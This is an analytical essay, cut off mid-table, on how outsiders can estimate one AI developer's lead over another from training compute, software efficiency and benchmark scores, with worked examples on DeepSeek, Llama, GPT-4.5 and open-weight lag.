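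Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning does count as efficiency, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. The commenter also thought that good synthetic data is a product of better algorithms. Whether data gains count as algorithmic gains doesn't matter for effective compute, since $M$ includes both.

Byrnes's objection to Dario Amodei's guess of 4x a year matters more, because it concerns counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company triples its chips, and the larger cluster is so hard to coordinate that it runs at 40% of its theoretical speed instead of 60%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company now performs three times as many operations per day as before. If it also counts the recovery from 40% to 60% as a software gain of 1.5x, it will report 4.5 times the effective compute. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes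 gains like this, though he admits he is guessing about someone who knows far more about training than he does.

### One total for two kinds of training

After pre-training, the initial pass over large amounts of text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models learned to write long chains of reasoning this way, so a developer can also improve results by letting the model write more each time someone uses it. The compute used for this is called inference compute.

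In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimated how gains from more reinforcement learning compare with gains from more inference. He used OpenAI's charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. Ten times more of it gives about the same gain as three times more inference, and 10,000 times more gives about the same gain as 100 times more inference. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000 times.

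Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training, using two earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference is worth a 100-fold increase in training. If those estimates are right, matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would then be worth about a 2.2-fold increase in pre-training.

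Suppose a developer increases only its reinforcement learning, keeping its pre-training fixed at $10^{26}$ FLOP and its software unchanged. The reference software uses pre-training alone.

| Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total training compute (FLOP) | Rise in total | Rise in effective compute | Apparent change in $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | $1.01\times10^{26}$ | | | |
| $10^{25}$ | $1.1\times10^{26}$ | 1.09 | 2.2 | Doubles |
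| $10^{26}$ | $2\times10^{26}$ | 1.8 | 2.2 | Up by a fifth |
| $10^{27}$ | $1.1\times10^{27}$ | 5.5 | 2.2 | Falls by 60% |

The developer has added only compute, yet its multiplier first doubles and later collapses. A FLOP total counts every operation equally, so $M$ varies with how much compute each gain from reinforcement learning takes, which is little early on and much more later. Two developers with the same total could also have split it differently, and an outsider who knew only the totals would attribute the difference in results to software.

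Ord read his slopes from charts of only OpenAI's models on one kind of test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the first two charts. He calls the comparison with pre-training an educated guess. But the third row of the table was realistic by mid-2025, when xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training.

A large increase in pre-training can also look disappointing if the developer does too little afterwards. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) described OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as perhaps the only model at the time with a solid tenfold increase in effective compute, and raised the possibility that its modest results came from poor reinforcement learning.

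Training compute leaves out inference. By Ord's reading, reinforcement learning added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, and most of their improvement came from answers about 30 times longer. A developer can therefore raise a model's score without changing its training by having it write longer answers, but it pays for the extra tokens every time. If A's model uses 30 times as many tokens on a test as B's, the measured multiplier reflects both A's software and its spending on inference. A fair comparison has to give both models the same number of tokens or the same budget.

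### Distillation turns the leader's hardware into the follower's software

DistilBERT is an early example of how much compute distillation can save. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a small language model partly to imitate Google's larger BERT. Their model was 40% smaller and 60% faster, and it kept 97% of BERT's language understanding. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of BERT's compute, so its efficiency multiplier relative to BERT's recipe is about 33 if we ignore the small loss in quality.

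DistilBERT's 33-fold saving in training compute, like any saving from distillation, depends on having the stronger model first. Training BERT and then DistilBERT takes 103% of BERT's compute, so a developer starting from nothing gets a multiplier slightly below 1 from distillation. A developer with 33 times the compute can train a larger model whether or not anyone has trained one before.

Distillation can look like steady software progress, even if the method never improves. Byrnes thinks it explains most of the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given quality. A commenter replied that distillation should give a single jump, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered with an example in which one developer distils an older version of Anthropic's Claude Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a newer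 version into a model with 40 billion. The two small models might score the same, because the better teacher makes up for the smaller size.

For two rivals, the example means that the leader's spending on compute can raise the follower's multiplier. Suppose B distils A's model every year with the same methods and the same compute. If A trains with ten times as many chips next year, B's model improves too. Since B's compute hasn't changed, the formula counts the whole improvement as better software at B.

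Epoch AI cites DeepSeek, which seemed to match OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute, as an example of a debate that depends on the speed of software progress. Comparing the two training compute figures can't settle that debate, because DeepSeek could have matched o1 with less compute either by finding a much better recipe or by learning from a stronger model's outputs.

### More hardware helps a developer find better software

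Developers find better software by running experiments that use chips, but the formula multiplies $M$ by $C$ as if a developer could change one without affecting the other.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how many. He listed 36 pre-training innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how many operations the researchers used and how fast their hardware was. A few examples show how much the requirements vary:

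| Innovation | Purpose | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Network design | $4\times10^{19}$ | Less than 1 |
| AdamW | Adjusting parameters | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | Less than 1 |
| FlashAttention | Faster attention on a chip | $6.2\times10^{20}$ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Splitting a model across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations. Some of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so testing them doesn't require training a whole model, though it can still require a large cluster.

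Barnett then asked how many innovations researchers could have made with limited compute. If they had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to the speed of eight H100s, they could still have made about half. He concludes that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. A developer that trails another because it has few chips can therefore still find many of the important software innovations.

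The compute requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew 2.5 times a year and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1 times a year, while hardware performance per dollar grew only about 1.3 times. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and everything that companies keep secret, so the research used more compute than they show. But his researchers had little reason to save compute and might have managed with less.

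Forethought adds that more compute makes some innovations easier to notice. When a technique's advantage grows with scale, even a poor implementation will stand out in a large enough experiment. Forethought gives the example of a badly built Transformer, which would still obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale because it might be 100 times better, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one.

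Researchers disagree about how much the need for compute limits software progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against the objection that AI systems doing AI research would soon run short of compute for experiments.

Software also limits how much hardware a developer can use. Patel and Han think many model improvements helped mainly by making larger runs possible, because long runs on big clusters tend to become unstable or run out of memory. An improvement like that has a multiplier near 1 in a small experiment, but without it a developer couldn't use ten times the chips.

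So the earlier split of A's sixfold lead, three fifths from compute and two fifths from software, doesn't show what caused the lead. If A found its better recipe because it had the chips to run more experiments, then its chips account for more than three fifths. Taking away half of A's chips would immediately reduce its compute and also slow its later software progress.

Chips can also run a model after training, which better training software can't do. Suppose developer H has ten times the chips of developer S, and S has ten times the software efficiency, so their models are equally good. If H enlarges its network and its training text in equal proportion, its network has about 3.2 times as many parameters as S's, and each answer takes about 3.2 times as much compute. With ten times the chips, H can still run about three copies of its model for every copy S runs, and it can sell that capacity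 or use it for research.

### When a rough equivalence is good enough

Epoch AI says that treating better software as extra compute is oversimplified but helps show why software progress matters. This is reasonable for a forecast of the whole field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly 2- to 6-fold. If efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of 2 in the exchange rate between software and hardware would put the forecast off by only about three months.

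Treating software and hardware gains as interchangeable also causes less error in an aggregate than in a comparison of two companies. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate total AI production in the United States and adjust it for the pace of algorithmic progress. In a national total, one company's strength in code and another's in general knowledge partly cancel, and a model distilled from a rival's still counts as output.

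Forecasters used years when compute, data and algorithms all grew together to estimate how much a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model, so their forecasts depend on that mix staying roughly the same. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If that continues, those estimates will become less reliable, and an error of a factor of 2 each year would compound.

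Errors matter much more when comparing two developers than when forecasting. The developers may have deliberately chosen different mixes of hardware and software, and the ratio between them is small next to a year's growth. With an error of a factor of 2, which shifts a forecast by three months, A's sixfold lead over B could be anything from threefold to twelvefold.

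## Can an outsider calculate one developer's lead over another?

Calculating A's sixfold lead over B took only a few multiplications, because the example began with each developer's training compute and efficiency multiplier. An outsider comparing two real companies usually has only published test scores and some clues about compute, and works in four steps:

1. Estimate the training compute behind each company's model.
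2. Compare the models on the same tests, and use a scaling curve to convert the gap in scores into a ratio of effective compute.
3. Divide that ratio by the ratio of training compute. What is left is the software ratio, which is one developer's efficiency multiplier divided by the other's.
4. Multiply the compute ratio by the software ratio to get the lead.

Step 4 reverses step 3, so the calculated lead is always the ratio from step 2. The procedure can still split a lead into hardware and software parts if the compute estimates are good.

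### Two models whose developers published enough

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. Both models are long out of date, but they make a good test case because anyone can download them and both companies reported how much text the models were trained on.

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives an estimate of training compute for both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. For mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

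$$C_{\text{DeepSeek}} = 6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (14.8\times10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$$

$$C_{\text{Meta}} = 6 \times (405\times10^{9}) \times (15.6\times10^{12}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}$$

Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also gives $3.8\times10^{25}$. Meta therefore used about 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek. Someone who counted all 671 billion of DeepSeek's parameters would get $6\times10^{25}$ and wrongly conclude that DeepSeek used more.

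Counting operations per token gives nearly the same answer. *How DeepSeek Did It* reports 250 billion for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. Multiplying each figure by the number of training tokens gives $3.7\times10^{24}$ and $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, a ratio of about 10.

Many people doubted DeepSeek's figures, so Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* checked them against the hardware. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 55 days. At their theoretical speed for 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could have performed about $1.4\times10^{25}$ operations in that time, and the run needed only 23% of that. Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs, and thought the low percentage made the run look expensive, if anything. Mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's are hard to train efficiently because the chips have to exchange so much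 data.

The number of training tokens is harder to verify. Amodei points out in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can check the size of DeepSeek's network but not how much text it was trained on.

### The software ratio depends on the test

DeepSeek tested both models before post-training, using the same setup. DeepSeek-V3 was ahead in mathematics (61.6 to 49.0 on the MATH benchmark) and in programming (65.2 to 54.9 on HumanEval). Llama was ahead in reading comprehension (56.8 to 51.3 on RACE-High). On the Pile, the collection of mixed text described earlier, their losses were almost the same.

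If the two models count as equally capable, they have the same effective compute. DeepSeek's software must then be 11.5 times as efficient as Meta's, and neither company leads.

Without the assumption of equality, an outsider has to convert each gap in scores into compute. They can use the power law from Kaplan and colleagues for the Pile, and Meta's models for two other tests, MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B with almost the same recipe as the 405B model but about a sixth of the compute. The smaller model scored 66.4 on MMLU-Pro and 46.7 on GPQA, and the larger one scored 73.3 and 51.1.

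| Basis of comparison | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek's effective compute relative to Meta's | DeepSeek's software relative to Meta's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed equal | | | 1 | 11.5 |
| Loss on the Pile (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 | 0.8 | 9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3 | 75.9 | 2 | 23 |
| GPQA | 51.1 | 59.1 | 26 | 300 |

The estimate of 300 isn't credible because it assumes that Llama's scores would keep rising in a straight line for more than an order of magnitude beyond Meta's largest model. The MMLU-Pro and GPQA scores also come from the finished models, which each company tested in its own way, and DeepSeek had trained its finished model partly on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The Pile comparison avoids these problems, but a model's loss on general text is a poor guide to its skill at science questions. Even for a pair of models with unusually good data, the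 inferred software ratio ranges from 9 to 300.

The calculation also compares the recipes the companies used, which may not be the best they had. Meta wrote that it chose an ordinary network over mixture-of-experts to keep training as stable as possible. Timing matters a little too, because the models came out five months apart, and software that improves threefold a year would improve 1.6-fold in that time.

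### Was DeepSeek's efficiency on trend?

In his essay, Amodei argued that DeepSeek-V3's training cost fit the existing trend of falling costs. He compared the model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. At his rate of fourfold progress a year, matching those models should have cost 3 to 4 times less by the time DeepSeek trained its own. DeepSeek-V3 was also weaker, by his estimate a factor of 2 on the scaling curve. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so he considered a training cost eight times lower "totally normal".

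Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". DeepSeek's reported cost was $5.6 million, based on a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost about five times as much as DeepSeek's model. That is a smaller saving than the trend predicts, which fits Amodei's view that DeepSeek was on trend at best. If Sonnet cost $50 million, it cost about nine times as much, and DeepSeek was slightly ahead of the trend.

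This is the four-step procedure with dollars in place of FLOP. Anthropic leads by a factor of 2 and has spent 8 times as much, so DeepSeek's software gets 4 times as much out of each dollar. One year of progress at Amodei's fourfold yearly rate accounts for all of that difference, so DeepSeek had roughly the software that a US company should have had by the end of 2024. Amodei was defending US export controls on chips and runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and the yearly rate was his own guess. At threefold a year, the expected saving would be a factor of 6 instead of 8.

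Epoch AI independently came to a similar conclusion, with a best guess that DeepSeek trailed the leading US companies in software efficiency by about six months, which is a factor of 2 at Amodei's rate. Epoch AI's later *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, at $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP and OpenAI's comparable o1 at $4\times10^{25}$. That is a tenfold saving, fairly close to the eightfold saving Amodei called normal. But Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate", based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little extra compute.

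Even the figure for R1 involves some guesswork. Epoch AI estimated that the main round of reinforcement learning took about $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, but it had to assume, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, that each training step used 1,024 questions. If each step used 512, the estimate would be half as large.

A reader in the online discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, an early version of R1 that the ARC-AGI benchmark team considered more important than R1. This may be a fair complaint about how he presented DeepSeek's research, but it doesn't affect his cost calculation, which concerns DeepSeek-V3.

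DeepSeek can be about ten times as efficient as Meta and still be level with Anthropic or behind it. That would mean Meta's recipe was unusually inefficient by the standards of the leading companies.

### A stronger model with less compute

Ranking developers by training compute alone, to avoid relying on software ratios, can be misleading. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, very likely used more compute in its final training run than GPT-5, released that August, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). But GPT-5 was better at coding, search and many other useful tasks.

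Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New reasoning techniques then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they allow a developer to cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched, using the new techniques, by one that costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train. Ranking the two models by spending would put the first ahead by a factor of about 9, even though they perform equally well.

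OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors such as Anthropic were gaining customers.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other, to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and its scores matched or exceeded the Llama trend. The extra compute had roughly the expected effect, so GPT-4.5 wasn't a failed run. A better recipe with less compute then overtook it.

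In general, a developer with more compute leads only if the ratio of its compute to its rival's is larger than the rival's software advantage. An outsider who measured OpenAI's progress by the compute of its newest flagship model would have concluded that the company fell back in August 2025.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Redwood Research found that xAI's Grok 3, another of the largest runs of that period, wasn't much better than models trained with far less compute. Judging by how fast Grok 3 produces text, its network was too small for the compute used to train it, and public reports may also have overstated that compute.

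An outsider might still be able to rank two developers if one has far more compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling the leaders' models. It weakly concludes that all three together probably can't close the gap, though distillation may narrow it several-fold. But DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of its compute. A tenfold compute advantage seems to indicate a lead only if the developer with more compute also has good software, and the outsider would have to know that already.

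### The final training run is only part of a developer's compute

These figures all describe a single training run. DeepSeek's report says its stated costs exclude earlier research and experiments. Press reports said DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips in total, of which the V3 run used 2,048. Amodei guessed that this total was within a factor of 2 or 3 of what the major US companies had.

OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. Epoch AI also found that final training runs used a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

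A developer's spare compute won't appear in a comparison of two models until it has produced something, so the developer may be further ahead, or less far behind, than its latest model suggests.

It isn't always clear which operations belong to the final run. If a company uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, an outsider could reasonably either include the large model's training compute in the smaller one's total or leave it out. That choice alone can change the compute ratio several-fold.

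### What outsiders know about the 2026 models

Outside estimates of training compute do exist for some of the 2026 frontier models, but they rely on much weaker evidence. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate of about $10^{27}$ FLOP for both Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. It starts from electricity:

- In late 2025, each company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, of which a training run might use 300 megawatts.
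- That is enough for about 200,000 H100s, or about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either would have a theoretical speed of about $4\times10^{20}$ 8-bit operations a second.
- At 40% of that speed, three months of training comes to about $1.3\times10^{27}$ FLOP.

This is an estimate of what the companies could have done. If a company trained in 16-bit arithmetic, for example, its total would be about half as large. The estimate also can't be used to compare the two companies, because it assumes the same power, duration and efficiency for both.

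The press has not reported how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release in September 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained it on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The article doesn't name the chip, so any estimate of compute from these figures needs assumptions.

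| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 90 days | 120 days |
| Chip and arithmetic | H100, 16-bit | GB200, 8-bit |
| Theoretical speed per chip (operations a second) | 989 trillion | About 5,000 trillion |
| Share of that speed achieved | 30% | 45% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | $2.3\times10^{26}$ | $2.3\times10^{27}$ |

Astra could have used a quarter as much compute as the LessWrong estimate for Mythos, or twice as much. The higher figure may be closer, since Infobae expects the next model to use GB200s, but that is only a guess about Astra's chips.

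Broader data can fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but the totals cover research, training and serving customers, so they don't show how much went into any one model. Epoch AI also counts models above various compute thresholds. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model in its data above $10^{26}$ FLOP. The counts include only models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so a developer that reveals nothing may be missing.

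Scores are easier to find, but they don't agree on who leads. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these values for the Epoch Capabilities Index and two versions of it restricted to one field:

| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. OpenAI's inferred lead in effective compute is above 1 on the overall index and below 1 on software engineering, whatever the conversion rate between points and compute.

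### How wrong could the answer be?

Suppose an outsider estimates A's lead over B from separate evidence about hardware and software. The outsider estimates a compute ratio of 3, which is probably right to within a factor of 2 (1.5 to 6), and a software ratio of 2, which is probably right to within a factor of 3 (0.67 to 6). The best estimate of the lead is still their product, 6.

Errors in a product add up on a log scale. If they are independent, they are unlikely both to be large in the same direction, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

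$$\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} = \sqrt{0.48 + 1.21} \approx 1.30$$

Since $e^{1.30}$ is about 3.7, the lead is known only to within a factor of 3.7, so it could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 22.

| What the outsider knows | Range for the lead |
|---|---|
| Compute ratio within a factor of 2, software ratio within a factor of 3 | 1.6 to 22 |
| Compute ratio exactly, software ratio within a factor of 3 | 2 to 18 |
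| Compute ratio within a factor of 2, software ratio exactly | 3 to 12 |
| As in the first row, but both errors at their limits in the same direction | 1 to 36 |

Better information about chips helps only a little. Even if A and B both published their exact training compute, the range would narrow only from 1.6–22 to 2–18, because most of the uncertainty comes from software.

The chance that B is actually ahead also depends on what "within a factor of" means. If each range covers 90% of the possibilities, and the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, the chance is about 1%. If each covers only two thirds, it is about 8%. Either way, an outsider could reasonably say that A is ahead, but not whether its lead is a factor of 3 or 15.

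### The lead restates the gap in scores

The calculation above needs a software ratio that doesn't come from the scores. If the outsider gets it from the scores, as the four-step procedure does, the errors are no longer independent. Overestimating A's compute then makes A's software look worse by the same factor, so the two errors cancel.

| Estimated compute ratio | Software ratio inferred from the scores | Lead |
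|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |

The outsider could have the compute estimate wrong by any amount and still get 6. This may look like precision, but the compute estimate has no effect on the result. On the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where capability rises by $k$ for each unit of $\ln E$, the lead is

$$\frac{E_A}{E_B} = e^{(S_A - S_B)/k}$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two models' capability scores. Neither company's training compute appears in it. With the average slope of 0.168, a gap of 0.30 gives a lead of 6. The flattest of the three Llama families, with a slope of 0.12, gives a lead of 12, and the steepest, with 0.20, gives 4.5.

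A lead calculated this way is the gap in scores converted into compute. It is somewhat useful because it estimates how much more compute B would need to catch up using its current recipe, which a raw score can't do. But someone who says that A scores higher than B and also has six times the effective compute is counting the same evidence twice. Amodei makes a related concession in his essay, calling scaling-curve figures a crude average that misses strengths such as Claude's coding.

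The DeepSeek comparison was circular in the same way. The calculation started from an assumed lead of 1 and derived a software ratio of 11.5 from the compute estimates. That ratio would be wrong if the compute estimates were wrong, so it is a claim that other evidence could contradict.

### What would break the circle

An outsider needs evidence about software from a source other than the two models' scores. With a compute ratio, a software ratio and a slope from separate sources, the outsider could predict the gap in scores and then test the prediction against the actual gap.

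Controlled experiments on published techniques provide some evidence of this kind. Mixture-of-experts is the most obvious difference between DeepSeek's recipe and Meta's. Sanderson and colleagues estimate its gain at a factor of 7, which leaves a factor of 1.6 to explain out of the total of 11.5. Five months of progress at threefold a year would give about that much. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because other estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts range from 2 to 20. If the gain were 2, better data and DeepSeek's other changes would have to account for a factor of almost 6.

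Researchers could also train smaller models with both recipes, since the two companies described their designs in detail. But neither company released its training text, so the experiment would have to use the same text for both recipes. That would leave out any advantage in data, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest that data matters more than the rest of the recipe. The results also might not hold at full scale, because some gains depend on scale.

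tmychow's test of GPT-4.5 comes closer to a real prediction. The slope came from Meta's models and the compute ratio of 10 was known separately, so GPT-4.5 could have scored well below the line. The result also says something about software. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and at threefold progress a year, software should have contributed another factor of about 8. The scores should then have risen nearly twice as much as compute alone predicts. If GPT-4.5 was only on the line, OpenAI's pre-training software had improved much less than that, or Meta's slope doesn't apply to OpenAI's models. Checking the slope would take two OpenAI models with the same recipe and known, different amounts of compute, which outsiders don't have.

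## What does a given lead mean in months and in capability?

Developer B needs six times its present effective compute to match developer A's model. How long that takes depends on how fast B's effective compute grows, so the same sixfold lead can mean a few months or well over a year.

### From a ratio to months

Suppose B's effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years B has $E_B\,g^t$, and it matches A's present model when that equals $E_A$. Taking logarithms gives

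$$t = \frac{\ln(E_A/E_B)}{\ln g}$$

The yearly growth $g$ is the growth in training compute times the growth in the efficiency multiplier. If training compute grows 5-fold and software improvements raise the multiplier 3-fold, $g$ is 15, and a sixfold lead amounts to $\ln 6/\ln 15 = 1.79/2.71 = 0.66$ years, or about 8 months.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for B to match A's present model |
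|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 7.9 months |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 5.5 months |
| None | 3 | 3 | 19.6 months |

In the last row, B can't get more chips, perhaps because of export controls, and has to rely on better software. The 20 months may be an underestimate, since B also needs chips for the experiments that lead to better software.

Converting a lead into months takes a logarithm, so large disagreements about the inputs become smaller ones in months. Published rates of software progress range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, a sixfold lead is worth 8.5 months at the lowest rate and 3.8 months at the highest. The outsider's range of 1.6-fold to 22-fold for A's lead becomes 2 to 14 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

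The time B needs to reach A's present model depends only on B's growth rate. Calling that time "A's lead in months" assumes that A has been growing at the same rate, so that A was at B's present level 8 months ago, and that both will keep growing at that rate. Suppose instead that A grows 15-fold a year and B 10-fold. A passed B's present level 8 months ago, but B needs more than 9 months to reach A's. A year from now, A's lead in effective compute will have grown from 6-fold to 9-fold, and B will need more than 11 months to reach the model A has then.

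B can also match A's present model much sooner than it can catch up with A. If B's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and A's grows 10-fold, B matches that model in 8 months. But the gap shrinks by a factor of only 1.5 a year, so B takes 4.4 years to draw level.

### Is training compute still growing fivefold a year?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated that November, still gives fivefold yearly growth since 2020 for frontier language models. Its 90% interval for that growth is 4 to 6 times a year, which would change the 8 months only to between 7.4 and 8.7.

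The most recent part of the trend is poorly documented, though. The largest run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI has no compute estimates for leading 2026 models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether growth slowed in 2026.

There are reasons to expect growth to slow. Part of it came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI found had lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. In May 2025, Redwood Research similarly estimated 3.5-fold annual growth by multiplying growth in spending (2.6 times a year) by growth in computation per dollar (1.35 times a year).

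The supply of chips may slow growth further. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the world's total AI compute, which they can't do indefinitely. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate and software kept improving 3-fold a year, a sixfold lead would equal almost 11 months, compared with 9 months if training compute grew 3.5-fold a year. A slowdown across the industry therefore makes an existing lead last longer, as long as the leader slows down no more than its rivals.

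### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers can also measure a lag directly, without estimating compute, by finding when the leaders had a model as good as the follower's current one. Epoch AI did this for open-weight models, which anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the record holder wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months.

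That figure depends on a lenient rule for what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

The gap in points suggests an even longer lag. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about 7 months of progress. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

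Dividing points by points per year gives the same answer as the formula with logarithms. With the slope $k$ from earlier, a gap of $\Delta S$ points is a lead of $e^{\Delta S/k}$, and a record that rises by $r$ points a year implies $g = e^{r/k}$. Then

$$t = \frac{\Delta S/k}{r/k} = \frac{\Delta S}{r}$$

and the slope $k$ drops out. This is a real advantage of months over ratios, because $k$ was the weak point in converting scores into effective compute. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and 24 points apart on the public index, so 8 points is about 0.35 units. With the average slope of the three Llama families, that is an 8-fold lead. With the steepest slope it is 6-fold, and with the flattest 18-fold. The lag is 7 months in all three cases.

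The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and also ran them on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On one range, called The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

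The two open-weight models came from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek.

| Model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
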